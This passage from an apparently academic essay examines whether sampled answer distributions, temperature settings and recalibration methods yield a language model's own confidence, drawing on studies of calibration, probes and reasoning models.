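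Lamb and colleagues used the seven definitions to test whether their main finding, that tuning the temperature improves the results, held under each one, and it did. They did not offer all seven as rival accounts of what a model believes. An odd definition does no harm in such a test, but it would in a report that gave the resulting figure as the model's confidence in G12C.

### The mean and the median

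A defender of sampling can reply that having several summaries to choose from is not a problem. A country's mean and median incomes differ because they measure different features of the same set of incomes, and the difference is no reason to doubt that those incomes are real. Similarly, the top share, the lead, pairwise agreement and entropy could all be faithful summaries of one answer distribution.

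This reply is right about plain functions of the distribution. If the distribution belongs to the model, so do its entropy and the probability that two draws agree. The researcher chooses to measure entropy, but the logits determine its value. The reply does not cover length-normalised scores, Lamb and colleagues' Bayesian measure, or a confidence that rises with the number of draws. Those depend on something besides the distribution, so they are not summaries of it.

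The reply is also a better defense of the distribution than of the word "confidence". A credence in G12C concerns one proposition. The share of G12C is at least the right kind of number to be a credence, since the shares of competing answers add up to 1. A lead of 0.30 or a pairwise agreement of 0.40 describes the whole set of answers, so neither could be the model's credence in G12C even if it had one. If answers with this split prove right 60 percent of the time, then 0.60 is calibrated and 0.30 and 0.40 are not, although all three come from the same ten responses. Economists seldom have this problem because they say which average they mean.

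The choice of summary can also have practical consequences. A hospital system that refers a question to a pharmacist whenever confidence falls below 0.5 would answer this one itself if it used the top share, but would refer it if it used pairwise agreement. Whoever picked the rule made that decision, even if every number came from the network. The researcher can reduce the effect of her choice on readers by publishing the counts, six, three and one, along with whatever figure she computes from them.

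## Telling sampling apart from recalibration

Published counts show how ten sampled answers split, but not how often the model is right when its answers split that way. To account for that, a researcher has to recalibrate, and the resulting figure then depends on an answer key as well as on the network. Recalibration is easy to confuse with sampling because the most popular method divides the logits by a temperature, as a sampler does.

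### Fitting a map to known answers

Recalibration has three steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers that the network did not see in training, and record the network's scores on them.
2. Pick a formula with a few adjustable numbers, and find the values that bring the adjusted scores closest to the known answers.
3. Freeze those values and apply the formula to scores on new questions.

One such formula, Platt scaling, works on yes-or-no questions. If z is the logit for yes, the adjusted probability is

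q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

where a and b come from the fit. With a = 0.5 and b = −0.2, for instance, a raw probability of 0.7 becomes 0.56 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.71. Temperature scaling has only one adjustable number, T. It divides all the logits by T before the softmax, so it works with any number of possible answers and never changes which of them comes first. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment has this last property.

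Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, showed how well temperature scaling works on modern networks. They trained image and document classifiers at T = 1, froze the weights, and chose the T with the lowest average loss on held-out examples, using the same loss as in training. They then sorted predictions into 15 groups by confidence, found the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct predictions, and averaged the gaps. For a 110-layer network that sorts pictures into 100 categories, temperature scaling reduced the average gap from 16.53 to 1.26 percent.

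That network had been overconfident, as the held-out examples show. Guo and colleagues suggest this happens because, once a network classifies nearly all its training pictures correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising the network's confidence, even if this makes its probabilities worse on new pictures.

The best temperature T depends on the known answers, so it can differ even when the network's output is the same. Suppose a network gives its first, second and third choices probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on each of 100 questions. If the first choice is right on 47 questions, the second on 34 and the third on 19, the best T is about 2. If the counts are 78, 20 and 2, the best T is about 0.5.

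Mattei and Loureiro show how the best temperature depends on the known answers. At that temperature, the average loss on those answers equals the average loss predicted from the adjusted probabilities alone. They also show that if the model's first choice is right on every question, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero. A researcher who happened to collect only easy questions would therefore make the model look certain of everything.

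### One formula with two uses

Suppose the researcher draws ten answers about sotorasib at T = 2. She may have chosen 2 because she likes varied responses, or because it gave the lowest loss on a hundred questions with known answers. The sampler does the same arithmetic either way, so no one can tell from the ten answers why she chose 2. Mattei and Loureiro treat the two practices as one operation, though users of language models usually set the temperature by hand, while people who calibrate classifiers learn it from labelled data.

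One way to check whether a value of T came from labelled data is to ask whether it would change if different answers had been correct. A researcher who uses T = 1 by convention would still use it. A researcher who fitted T = 2 to the first set of counts above would have got T = 0.5 from the second set, and her figure for A in the running example would have been 0.78 instead of 0.47. Her figure therefore depends on information about which answers were correct, which was not in the network's output. If a model's own uncertainty has to be free of such outside information, only the conventional figure meets that requirement.

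The fitted value holds very little information. It reflects how reliable the network's probabilities are, on average, over one kind of question, and it can't help anyone decide between G12C and G12D. But people want a confidence figure to know how far to trust an answer, and here the fitted value accounts for the whole difference between 0.78 and 0.47.

Passing is also no argument in a value's favour. A temperature chosen by rolling dice would pass.

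### The history of 0.5

Kuhn and colleagues used labelled data to choose their sampling temperature of 0.5. They sampled answers to TriviaQA questions at different temperatures and marked an answer right if it shared a long enough sequence of words with the reference answer. They then computed the AUROC at each temperature, and it was highest at 0.5. They call semantic entropy unsupervised because it needs no labelled data or further training, but that is true only of the formula, not of how they chose the temperature.

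They attribute this to two competing effects of temperature. A higher temperature makes the responses more varied, so a set of them covers more of the possible meanings. But it also makes the responses less accurate, and less accurate models are typically worse at estimating uncertainty. A temperature of 0.5 struck the best balance.

Anyone can use a temperature of 0.5 without labelled questions, but people use it because it did well when answers were scored against an answer key. Those results came from OPT, a family of models that were only pretrained, and 0.5 may not suit other models. The experiments in *Generating with Confidence* (2023) mostly used T = 1. At 0.5, the responses differed less, and sampling-based methods had more trouble estimating uncertainty.

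So when someone applies 0.5 to a new model, it is more a well-regarded convention than a fitted value, because it reflects the mistakes of other networks. A researcher who uses it adds almost no information about how often her model is right, but she can't defend it as a fact about her model either.

### A temperature fitted to 60,000 questions

Lamb and colleagues wanted to replace such conventions with a temperature fitted to each model and set of questions. They used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, and three question sets. TriviaQA and Natural Questions test what a model remembers, while SQuAD questions come with a passage that contains the answer.

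For each model and question set, they fitted T on roughly 60,000 questions by lowering the loss on the reference answers' tokens. They used another 2,000 questions to choose the variant of the fit with the smallest average squared gap between confidence and correctness. They then drew ten responses to each of 2,000 test questions.

The table gives their results for Qwen-2.5-7B, with entropy computed from the counts alone. The AUROC measures how well that entropy predicts whether a separate final answer is right. The model produced this answer greedily, by taking the most likely token at every step. Calibration error is the average gap between the share of samples that give the most common answer and how often that answer is right.

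| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted temperature | 1.80 | 2.41 | 1.75 |
| AUROC at T = 1 | 0.755 | 0.690 | 0.590 |
| AUROC at T = 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.749 | 0.653 |
| AUROC at the fitted T | 0.849 | 0.758 | 0.707 |
| Calibration error at T = 1 | 0.308 | 0.487 | 0.051 |
| Calibration error at T = 0.5 | 0.165 | 0.319 | 0.050 |
| Calibration error at the fitted T | 0.080 | 0.155 | 0.058 |

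In the paper, the label "Base" on the T = 1 results means the instruction-tuned model without any adjustment. Elsewhere, "base model" often means a pretrained-only model, but the poor figures at T = 1 are not evidence about those models.

Fitting the temperature clearly beat T = 1, but its lead over T = 0.5 was small and inconsistent on the two memory tests. Lamb and colleagues tried seven ways of turning responses into confidences, and T = 0.5 gave the higher AUROC on Natural Questions under five of them. This is not very surprising, since they didn't choose the fitted temperature for its AUROC. On SQuAD, where Qwen answers about 94 percent of questions correctly, there was little calibration error to remove. Fitting slightly increased that error, while the AUROC rose by more than 0.1.

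Lamb and colleagues also tried methods with many more adjustable numbers, including a form of Platt scaling with two numbers for every token in the vocabulary and a small neural network that set a separate temperature at each position in the text. On TriviaQA these reached 0.832 and 0.834, about the same as T = 0.5. The network often brought its loss on the calibration questions to almost zero. Lamb and colleagues think it did this by fitting common filler words, which have little to do with what an answer means.

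In the table, temperatures of 0.5 and 1.80 both gave a much lower calibration error on TriviaQA than a temperature of 1, which is hard to explain. Lowering the temperature normally raises the share of the top answer, and raising it does the reverse. If the shares at T = 1 were too high, 0.5 should have made the calibration error worse, and if they were too low, 1.80 should have. The most common answer may have changed with the temperature, which could be part of the reason. But the AUROC shows the same pattern, and the greedy answers used to compute it don't depend on the temperature. Lamb and colleagues offer no explanation. Until someone does, their results are better evidence that the temperature matters than that 1.80 is the right one.

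### Before and after the score

When the researcher applies a correction also matters. AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the questions. A strictly increasing map, which always turns a higher score into a higher score, preserves that ranking and so cannot change the AUROC. Platt scaling with a positive *a* is such a map. If the researcher applies it to the share of the top answer after sampling, her percentages change but the ranking does not. She can then report that the ranking came from the model under her settings and that the percentages came partly from an answer key.

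Changing the temperature before sampling can reorder the questions by entropy and so change the AUROC, which no strictly increasing map of the finished entropies can do. The running example has a higher entropy than the question whose answers have probabilities 0.55 and 0.45 when T = 1, but a lower one when T = 0.5. If the model gets the running example right and the other question wrong, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the AUROC for this pair from 0 to 1.

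Temperature scaling in the style of Guo and colleagues involves no sampling, but it too can reorder questions by top probability when there are three or more possible answers. It keeps the answers to each question in the same order, so accuracy stays the same. For example, a question with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01 has a higher top probability than one with 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, but at T = 0.5 the top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.63. With only two possible answers, the questions can't change order because the adjusted top probability always rises with the raw one.

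The source of a value and the point at which it enters are therefore separate matters, and all four combinations occur:

| | Enters before the draws | Enters after the score is finished |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | T = 1 by convention | The Bayesian Sampler's correction with β = 1 |
| Fitted to known answers | The 1.80 for Qwen on TriviaQA | Platt scaling of the top share |

The result is hardest to credit to the model at T = 1.80, because the answer key helped choose that setting. The key influenced both the percentages and the ranking, so some of the rise in AUROC from 0.755 to 0.849 is due to it. One can fairly reply that T was the same for every test question, so whatever separated one question from another was already in the logits, and the key only helped choose a setting that made the difference clear. That is a good argument that the model can distinguish easy questions from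 hard ones, but it doesn't make any particular percentage the model's own.

### Spreading the draws over several temperatures

Fitting a temperature takes labelled questions for every new model and subject. To avoid that work, Cecere, Bacciu and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Temperature*, draw each response at a different temperature instead of looking for the best one. They found that the best fixed temperature for semantic entropy varied a great deal. For Falcon-40B it was 0.6 on TriviaQA and 0.3 on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, while for the smaller Falcon-7B-Instruct it was 1.0 on TriviaQA.

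The general method picks temperatures at random from a range. In their experiments, Cecere and colleagues drew five responses per question, taking the temperatures without replacement from five evenly spaced values: 0.1, 0.325, 0.55, 0.775 and 1.0. Every question therefore used all five temperatures. Despite the method's name, only their order was random, and the order doesn't affect the counts.

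The tests covered four models, four sets of questions and several uncertainty scores. They compared each method with an "oracle", the fixed temperature that did best on the test questions, which nobody could know beforehand. The mixed temperatures fell short of the oracle's AUROC by 3.77 percent on average, compared with 5.34 percent for a fixed temperature chosen for its good average on other models and question sets, and 5.85 percent for a random fixed temperature. But the results were uneven, and the shortfall was 28 percent in one case where the score came from asking the model whether its own answer was true.

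Cecere and colleagues present this as eliminating the need for temperature calibration. That is a reasonable description for someone who wants an error detector and has no labelled questions. But a person still has to choose the range of temperatures, which matters if the aim is to know whose uncertainty has been measured. In the running example, drawing at the five temperatures gives A, B and C average shares of 0.78, 0.18 and 0.04, while a fixed temperature of 0.5 gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The mixture gives almost the same result as the old convention, without anyone having to name a single temperature.

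Widening the range from 0.1–1.0 to 0.1–2.0, still with five evenly spaced values, would lower A's share to 0.66. This is worth considering because Song and colleagues found that semantic entropy worked best at 1.4, the highest temperature they tried, and Lamb and colleagues fitted no temperature below 1. Still, the method passes the test that a fitted temperature fails, since its user needs no answer key, and a poor choice of range probably does less harm than a poor choice of a single temperature. She should report the range just as she would have reported the temperature.

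### A difference of degree

A good objection to this focus on where a value came from is that recalibration resembles pretraining. Pretraining fits billions of weights to text that people wrote, much of it true, and nobody concludes that the resulting probabilities belong to the writers. Recalibration fits one more number, typically with the same loss, as Mattei and Loureiro point out. If the billions of weights don't count as outside information, it is hard to see why this number should. Lamb and colleagues lean towards this view. They liken temperature fitting to the light retraining that adapts a model to a new subject, and write that fitting a temperature "adjusts the model's beliefs to align with the uncertainty of the new domain".

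The objection is right that there is no sharp mathematical line between sampling and recalibration. A network's last layer multiplies an internal vector by a table of weights to get the logits. Dividing every weight in that table by 1.80 and sampling at T = 1 gives the same distribution as sampling the original network at T = 1.80. If Qwen's developer had done this before release, the fitted temperature would now be part of the weights, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting probabilities were the network's.

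However, building in Lamb and colleagues' fitted values for Qwen would take three different networks, because the value was 1.80 on TriviaQA, 2.41 on Natural Questions and 1.75 on SQuAD. It also varied with the rule for combining responses, from 1.32 to 2.07 across the seven rules on TriviaQA alone. A model's beliefs about sotorasib should not depend on whether a researcher adds likelihoods or averages them.

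A temperature applied in a researcher's script also leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. When Kumaran and colleagues rescaled GPT-4o's probabilities, for example, this did not affect how often the model declined to answer. If the model's behaviour hasn't changed, it is hard to see how its beliefs have. A developer could make the model act on the fitted temperature by deploying it at 1.80, but in the running example this would cut the chance of answering A from 0.60 to 0.49, which few users would want.

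Researchers therefore often have a model answer greedily but measure its uncertainty at another temperature. Lamb and colleagues object that this mixes distinct beliefs of one model. They prefer to take the final answer from the most common group of sampled responses, which gave Qwen slightly higher AUROCs on TriviaQA: 0.766 at T = 1, 0.834 at T = 0.5 and 0.853 at the fitted temperature.

The two kinds of fitting also draw on different information. Text about sotorasib can raise the logit for G12C above the logit for G12D. A temperature can never do that, because it reflects only the network's track record. A weather forecaster who learns that her 90 percent forecasts come true only 70 percent of the time may start to lower them, and the lower figures are hers because she made the correction. If her editor lowers them before printing, the printed figures may be better, but they are the editor's.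 A researcher who fits a temperature is in the editor's position, while a model that saw its own track record and then changed its answers would be in the forecaster's position.

The objection is right that using outside data does not by itself disqualify a number as the model's own uncertainty. But whether this number is the model's own depends on whether the correction became part of the network or stayed in a separate script, and the objection does not settle that.

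A recalibrated figure comes from both the answer key and the network's raw scores. After fitting their single number, Guo and colleagues found that confidence came close to accuracy in every group of predictions, from the least confident to the most. One number can't achieve that unless the raw scores already rose and fell roughly in line with accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro trace the method back to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 as a test of calibration. Cox described one possible outcome as probabilities that "show the right general pattern of variation, but do not vary enough". If a network's probabilities fit that description, recalibration keeps their pattern and uses the answer key to set their scale.

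The scale still has to be fitted on the right kind of question. Guo and colleagues assume that the calibration questions and the new ones come from the same distribution, and the researcher has no large set of questions about cancer drugs. Suppose her model gives G12C a probability of 0.70 and G12D 0.30 at T = 1, each as a single token. She would report 0.62 for G12C with the temperature that Lamb and colleagues fitted to TriviaQA, and 0.59 with the one they fitted to Natural Questions. Neither dataset tests pharmacology, so her figure would depend on which set of general questions she used.

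## Why the answer distribution might carry uncertainty

Sampling at a temperature of 1 without cut-offs removes the distortions that Keeling and Street objected to, but it doesn't answer their deeper complaint. They want an account of how a network's credence, if it has one, would affect how often each answer is drawn. We have a familiar account for people, since someone who is about 95 percent sure of a fact will tend to give a figure near 95 when asked how sure they are. Keeling and Street knew of no comparable account for language models, so 95 answers of "David Fincher" in 100 draws might reflect a credence of 0.95 or might have nothing to do with one.

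Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple have since proposed a mechanism for part of this. They ask a narrower question, about calibration rather than credences. They group the responses by meaning, take the probability of the top answer as the confidence, and ask whether it matches how often that answer is right. Nobody trains a language model directly for this kind of calibration, so if it happens, ordinary training must produce it.

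### A correction that training should find

Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on many questions, but that answer is right on only 60 percent of them. Someone could improve the model without knowing anything else about these questions, by multiplying the probability of every response that gives the top answer by 0.643 and then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. This lowers the top answer's probability to 0.6. The part of the loss that depends on the split between the top answer and all others then falls from 0.696 to 0.673 nats per question. Pretraining adjusts the weights to lower this loss, so a correction this simple should not still improve a well-trained network.

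Nakkiran and colleagues call a model locally loss-optimal if no correction from a specified family would lower its loss. Here, the family contains every rule that raises or lowers the top answer's probability by an amount that depends on that probability. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions exactly when it is locally loss-optimal for this family. This holds for any model and any rule for grouping responses.

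A short calculation shows why. Take all the questions on which the top answer has probability c, and let q be the fraction on which it is right. Multiplying the probability of each top-answer response by exp(w) and rescaling changes the average loss by

−q × w + ln(1 − c + c × exp(w))

At w = 0 this curve has slope c − q. If the model is overconfident, c is larger than q and a slightly negative w lowers the loss, while if it is underconfident, a slightly positive w does. If c equals q, the slope is zero, and because the curve bends upwards everywhere, w = 0 is its lowest point and no correction lowers the loss. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is close to calibrated exactly when it is close to loss-optimal.

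The theorem applies to the distribution at the temperature used to compute the loss, normally T = 1. Sampling the running example at T = 0.5 would raise A's share from 0.60 to 0.78 without making A right more often. This strengthens the case for sampling at T = 1 from models that have only been pretrained.

The theory also concerns only the top answer. Making every answer's share match how often it is right would take a much larger family of corrections, which Nakkiran and colleagues think is too large for a network to learn. In the running example, the theory gives a reason to trust the 0.6 for A, but not the 0.3 for B or the 0.1 for C. Semantic entropy depends on all three, so a calibrated top share is not enough to make the entropy meaningful.

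### Why the model must anticipate its own answers

Showing that a real model is loss-optimal takes two steps beyond the equivalence, and Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that both are partly conjecture.

One step in the argument assumes that pretraining finds every correction that is easy for the network to learn. A theorem supports this in an idealised case. If small networks can represent a family of corrections, then none of those corrections can improve a somewhat larger network that has been trained to the lowest possible loss. Real training may not reach that loss. The assumption also has to hold separately for each kind of question on which calibration is measured, such as trivia or arithmetic, because errors in opposite directions could cancel out over the training text as a whole. This is plausible as long as the network can tell the kinds of question apart.

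The assumption would explain why language models differ from the overconfident image classifier that Guo and colleagues studied. Developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. People who train classifiers care about accuracy and often keep training after the held-out loss starts to rise.

The other step is that this particular correction is easy to learn. That is not obvious, because the correction applies to whole answers while the network can only adjust one token at a time. Suppose a response about sotorasib begins with "The" or "It", each with probability 0.5. After "The", 90 percent of responses go on to name G12C, and after "It" only 50 percent do, so G12C has a probability of 0.7 overall. To bring it down to 0.6, the network has to change the first token, before any drug target has been mentioned. Each token's new weight is

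old probability × (1 − 0.357 × g)

where g is the chance that a response continuing with that token ends in G12C. After rescaling, "The" falls from 0.50 to 0.45.

So before the first word, the network needs to estimate how likely it is to end up answering G12C in order to recognise the question as one that needs correcting. It also needs to estimate how that chance depends on each possible next token. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given these estimates, a small circuit can compute the corrected token probabilities, but it is still a conjecture that training would find such a circuit.

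This only requires the network to estimate its own answer in advance, whether or not that answer is right. That should be easy for the capital of France, but it may be impossible for a ten-step word problem without working through the steps. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect calibration from models that have only been pretrained and that answer directly. They see no reason to expect it when a model reasons first, or when its developer has trained it with a loss that does not reward matching frequencies.

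### The experiments

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition problems), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the deliberately hard SimpleQA. Each prompt included five worked examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, step by step. They sampled 50 responses per question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by final answer, and compared the share of the most common answer with how often it was right.

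| | Direct answers | Step-by-step answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained-only models | Well calibrated in nearly every test | Underconfident |
| Instruction-tuned models | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Among pretrained-only models answering directly, more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Calibration was similar whether the answers were phrases or full sentences, as one would expect if it depends on anticipating the answer and not its wording. The same models were also calibrated on the same math problems when they had to answer immediately, although they got many more wrong that way, so mathematics itself was not the obstacle to calibration.

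The results for instruction-tuned models agree with the poor calibration that Lamb and colleagues found at T = 1. But "instruction tuning" covers several procedures, and Nakkiran and colleagues separated two of them by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B. The first was only pretrained. The second also had supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict example responses with the same loss as in pretraining. The third had both supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response in a pair relative to the other. The first two were fairly well calibrated, and the third was much worse.

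The theory predicts this result. Supervised fine-tuning penalises a model whose probabilities differ from the frequencies in its examples, whereas DPO rewards a model for widening the gap between good and bad responses. The evidence comes from only one family of models, though, and the two stages also used different data. A DPO model could still be calibrated, but the theory gives no reason to expect it.

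In the most direct test of the mechanism, Nakkiran and colleagues checked whether the models that can anticipate their answers are the calibrated ones. They tested five pretrained-only Qwen2.5 models with three styles of answer, for 15 combinations, all on GSM8K. For each combination, they trained a small adapter, a set of extra weights added to the frozen network, to give the model's final answer immediately after reading the question. The training data were the model's own answers, 50 per question, whether right or wrong. They then measured how far the adapter's distribution was from the model's actual answer distribution. Calibration tended to be worse when this gap was larger.

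Nearly all the combinations with a large gap used step-by-step answers, so something else about those answers could explain the correlation. The exception was the smallest model answering in full sentences without any reasoning, which also had a large gap and was poorly calibrated. This case is more informative because step-by-step reasoning can't explain it, though a single case is weak support for the theory. The test also requires no answer key, since it uses only the model and the questions to predict whether the model will be calibrated.

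### Shares that are too low

When pretrained-only models solved mathematics problems step by step, the most common answer's share of the samples was unexpectedly lower than its chance of being correct. On a typical GSM8K problem, perhaps 60 percent of the runs reach the right answer, and the rest make various mistakes that lead to many different wrong answers. The most common answer has a share of 0.6, but over a hundred such problems it is right nearly every time.

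A share of 0.6 here is the chance that a single response is right, but it is far too low as a credence that the answer is, say, 42. Someone who knew that the model's mistakes lead to many different wrong answers would be nearly certain of 42 after seeing the counts. The spread in this case measures how often the model makes a mistake while working out an answer, and that can be high even when the answer is hardly in doubt.

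Training would remove the gap if the network could predict, when writing the first line of working, which openings lead to its most common final answer. Usually it can't, or the working would not be needed. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that their mechanism fails for the same reason that step-by-step reasoning is useful.

### Evidence from hidden states

Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, looked inside networks for the kind of advance estimate that the mechanism requires. They sampled ten answers to each question at T = 1, computed the semantic entropy, and trained a probe to predict from the network's internal activity whether the entropy would be high or low. The probe's AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. It was almost as high when the probe used the activity at the last token of the question, before the model had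 written anything.

This is less surprising for very short answers. The activity at that point determines the probabilities of the first token, and when an answer is only a word or two long, those probabilities already contain much of the spread. But the method also worked on full sentences, where the first token is often just "The". Some of the highest scores came from a set of biomedical questions with many yes-or-no items. These have low entropy because there are few possible answers, so a probe could score well by recognising the type of question.

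Kossen and colleagues therefore tested whether their probe's predictions depended on what the model could answer. They compared trivia questions with and without a passage containing the answer. With the passage, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 percent and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, although it had been trained only on questions without passages. So the network's activity contains information about how spread out its answers will be, at least for factual questions with short answers. As with any probe, this result doesn't show whether the network uses that information.

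Contrary to the theory, information about the final answer seems to be missing early in a model's reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained probes to read a model's final answer from its activity at each point in its reasoning, on 12 kinds of task. One task was to say whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list. The probe's accuracy stayed near 50 percent, no better than guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, and then rose above 90 percent. On easier tasks, such as common-sense questions, the early activity held a rough indication of the answer.

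A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, since a better probe might find it. A model that cannot anticipate its answers may also be calibrated for other reasons. For example, if it always counts the digits correctly, its top answer has a share of 1 and is always right. The finding by Xu and colleagues removes the reason to expect calibration on multi-step problems, which fits the errors Nakkiran and colleagues saw there.

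### Models that reason before answering

Many of the strongest current models reason at length before they answer, and their developers train them to do so by reinforcement learning. For such a model, the sum that gives an answer's probability can be split by line of reasoning, r:

P(a | x) = Σ p(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

By the time the reasoning ends, the second factor is usually close to 0 or 1, so nearly all the spread comes from the first. Results in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), a study of two small models on hard science questions, are consistent with this. The models' step-by-step responses averaged about 600 tokens, and at the single answer token the models were almost always close to certain. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that this was as true of responses that disagreed with the majority as of those that agreed.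 Their median margin was 20.52 nats, which makes the chosen token hundreds of millions of times as likely as its rival. The study infers that the variation lies in which chain of reasoning the model writes, but did not measure it there.

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) tracks how a model moves from an open question to a settled answer within a single response. The researchers stopped a model every 16 tokens, sampled 16 continuations from that point, and recorded the distribution of final answers. In one example, 12 is the most common answer at first, but its share then falls as 18's rises. By the formula above, these later distributions, averaged over all the reasoning the model might write, must equal the distribution at the start. Sampling repeatedly from the question alone measures only that starting distribution, so it describes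 the model before it reasons, not any single run.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues compared versions of the same models and found that the instruction-tuned ones had fewer candidate answers, switched between them less and settled on one earlier. These versions were also more accurate, so a narrower spread is not in itself a sign of overconfidence. It doesn't show progress either. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) notes that entropy can fall during reasoning because the model is settling on a wrong answer. Accuracy rises as entropy falls only if the steps that narrow the distribution tend, on average, to favour the correct answer, which is an extra assumption about the model.

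Althoubi offers the cleanest comparison, because the Qwen3 models can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. He drew eight answers per problem from two sizes of the model on five benchmarks, and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. On one set of 500 mathematics problems, for example, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. The result was much the same when he counted only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes, so the increase isn't just because the problems the model still gets wrong with reasoning are harder.

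Repeated sampling catches errors only when the wrong answers differ. With reasoning on, a model's wrong answers agree with each other more often, as correct answers do, but it also makes fewer mistakes. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right dropped from 37 to 14 percent on average. High agreement could therefore be either more or less trustworthy with reasoning on, and the rise in coinciding errors doesn't settle which. Althoubi also sampled both modes at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. A long chain of reasoning gives these settings thousands more tokens to act on, so they may have narrowed the two distributions by different amounts.

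*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is a larger study of calibration at T = 1 in models without this kind of training. It analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 draws per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the largest model's most common answer made up 89 percent of its draws on average and was right 48 percent of the time. On questions where at least 80 percent of the draws agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48 percent of the time. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, gave less consistent answers and was slightly more accurate.

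In Ding's results, asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step improved its calibration, narrowing the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.30 to 0.22. This is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' theory that reasoning removes a reason for calibration, because the model was already overconfident and had little calibration to lose. The improvement came from the top answer's accuracy, which rose from 52 to 58 percent. The model's confidence, measured by that answer's average share of the samples, barely changed, from 0.80 to 0.79.

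Together these results suggest that the direction of the error depends on how hard the questions are. On easy problems, mistakes differ from run to run and the share is too low, while on hard problems many runs make the same mistake and the share is too high. Nakkiran and colleagues found both patterns in instruction-tuned models reasoning step by step, the first on grade-school problems and the second on competition problems. A researcher who sees a reasoning model answer G12C in seven of ten runs can't tell from the count whether to adjust that share up or down.

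### What the reward leaves out

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, observe that training with one point per right answer rewards a model equally whether its wrong answers agree or differ. A model can learn to repeat one wrong answer, and its samples then agree just as they would if it knew the right one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that models become more confident, and more overconfident, during such training on mathematics.

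Yu and colleagues added a second reward. During training, the model answers each question eight times. The second reward increases with the number of other answers that agree if the answer is right, and decreases with that number if it is wrong. With a Llama model, the average calibration error over four sets of questions was 0.173 before training, 0.186 after training with the ordinary reward and 0.108 with the second reward added. The average AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.83. Two other models showed similar gains, but the ordinary reward had made little difference to calibration in any of the three. Yu and colleagues define confidence as exp(−entropy), which would be 0.41 for the running example, where the top share is 0.60, so their calibration errors are not comparable with the others in this section.

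Like fitting a temperature, the method needs an answer key. But it changes the model's weights, unlike a temperature set in a researcher's script, and users see answers drawn from the new spread. By the standard that separated the forecaster from her editor, there is a good case that this spread is the network's own. It is less clear that the network has learned to express degrees of doubt, because with two possible answers, the second reward, like the first, is highest when the model always gives the likelier one. Calibration improved in these experiments, but the form of the reward does not guarantee that improvement.

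### From calibration to belief

For pretrained-only models that answer directly, Nakkiran and colleagues have supplied much of what Keeling and Street said was missing. There is now a reason why the top answer's share of the samples should match its chance of being right, and many tests in which it does. It is still a question whether such a share is a credence.

The training loss rewards agreement with text, including its mistakes. In the theory, an answer is right when it matches the text that follows the question, which coincides with the truth only where writers are mostly correct. Nakkiran and colleagues accept this and would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

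A related worry is that a model might imitate a well-calibrated person without having confidence of its own. Pretraining consists entirely of imitating text by many different people, so a share of 0.7 for G12C might mean only that about 70 percent of people writing an answer at that point would put G12C. Similarly, a good model of dice gives each face a probability of one sixth because each face comes up that often, which doesn't require the model to have any doubt of its own.

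However, a probability that a language model learned by imitation could still be its own uncertainty. A weather forecaster may have learned everything she knows from past records, but her 70 percent for rain is still her credence because she acts on it. The theory of calibration doesn't require a language model to act on its 0.7 in any comparable way.

Calibration also describes a whole set of questions, so a perfectly calibrated 0.7 can still be a poor guide to any one of them. Even with a pretrained-only model that has an excellent record on trivia, the researcher therefore needs more than that record to arrive at a credence about one cancer drug.

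The strongest support for the inner-state reading comes from the condition that makes the mechanism work. If Nakkiran and colleagues are right, a calibrated network contains an estimate of its own answer distribution before it starts to write, and training has adjusted its output based on that estimate and how often such answers were correct. This would causally link something inside the network to how often its answers are correct, which is close to what Keeling and Street asked for. But the estimate is about what the model will say, and accurately predicting one's own words may not require any belief about the subject. An actor could know that she will say "G12C" in seven performances out of ten and perhaps have no beliefs about pharmacology.

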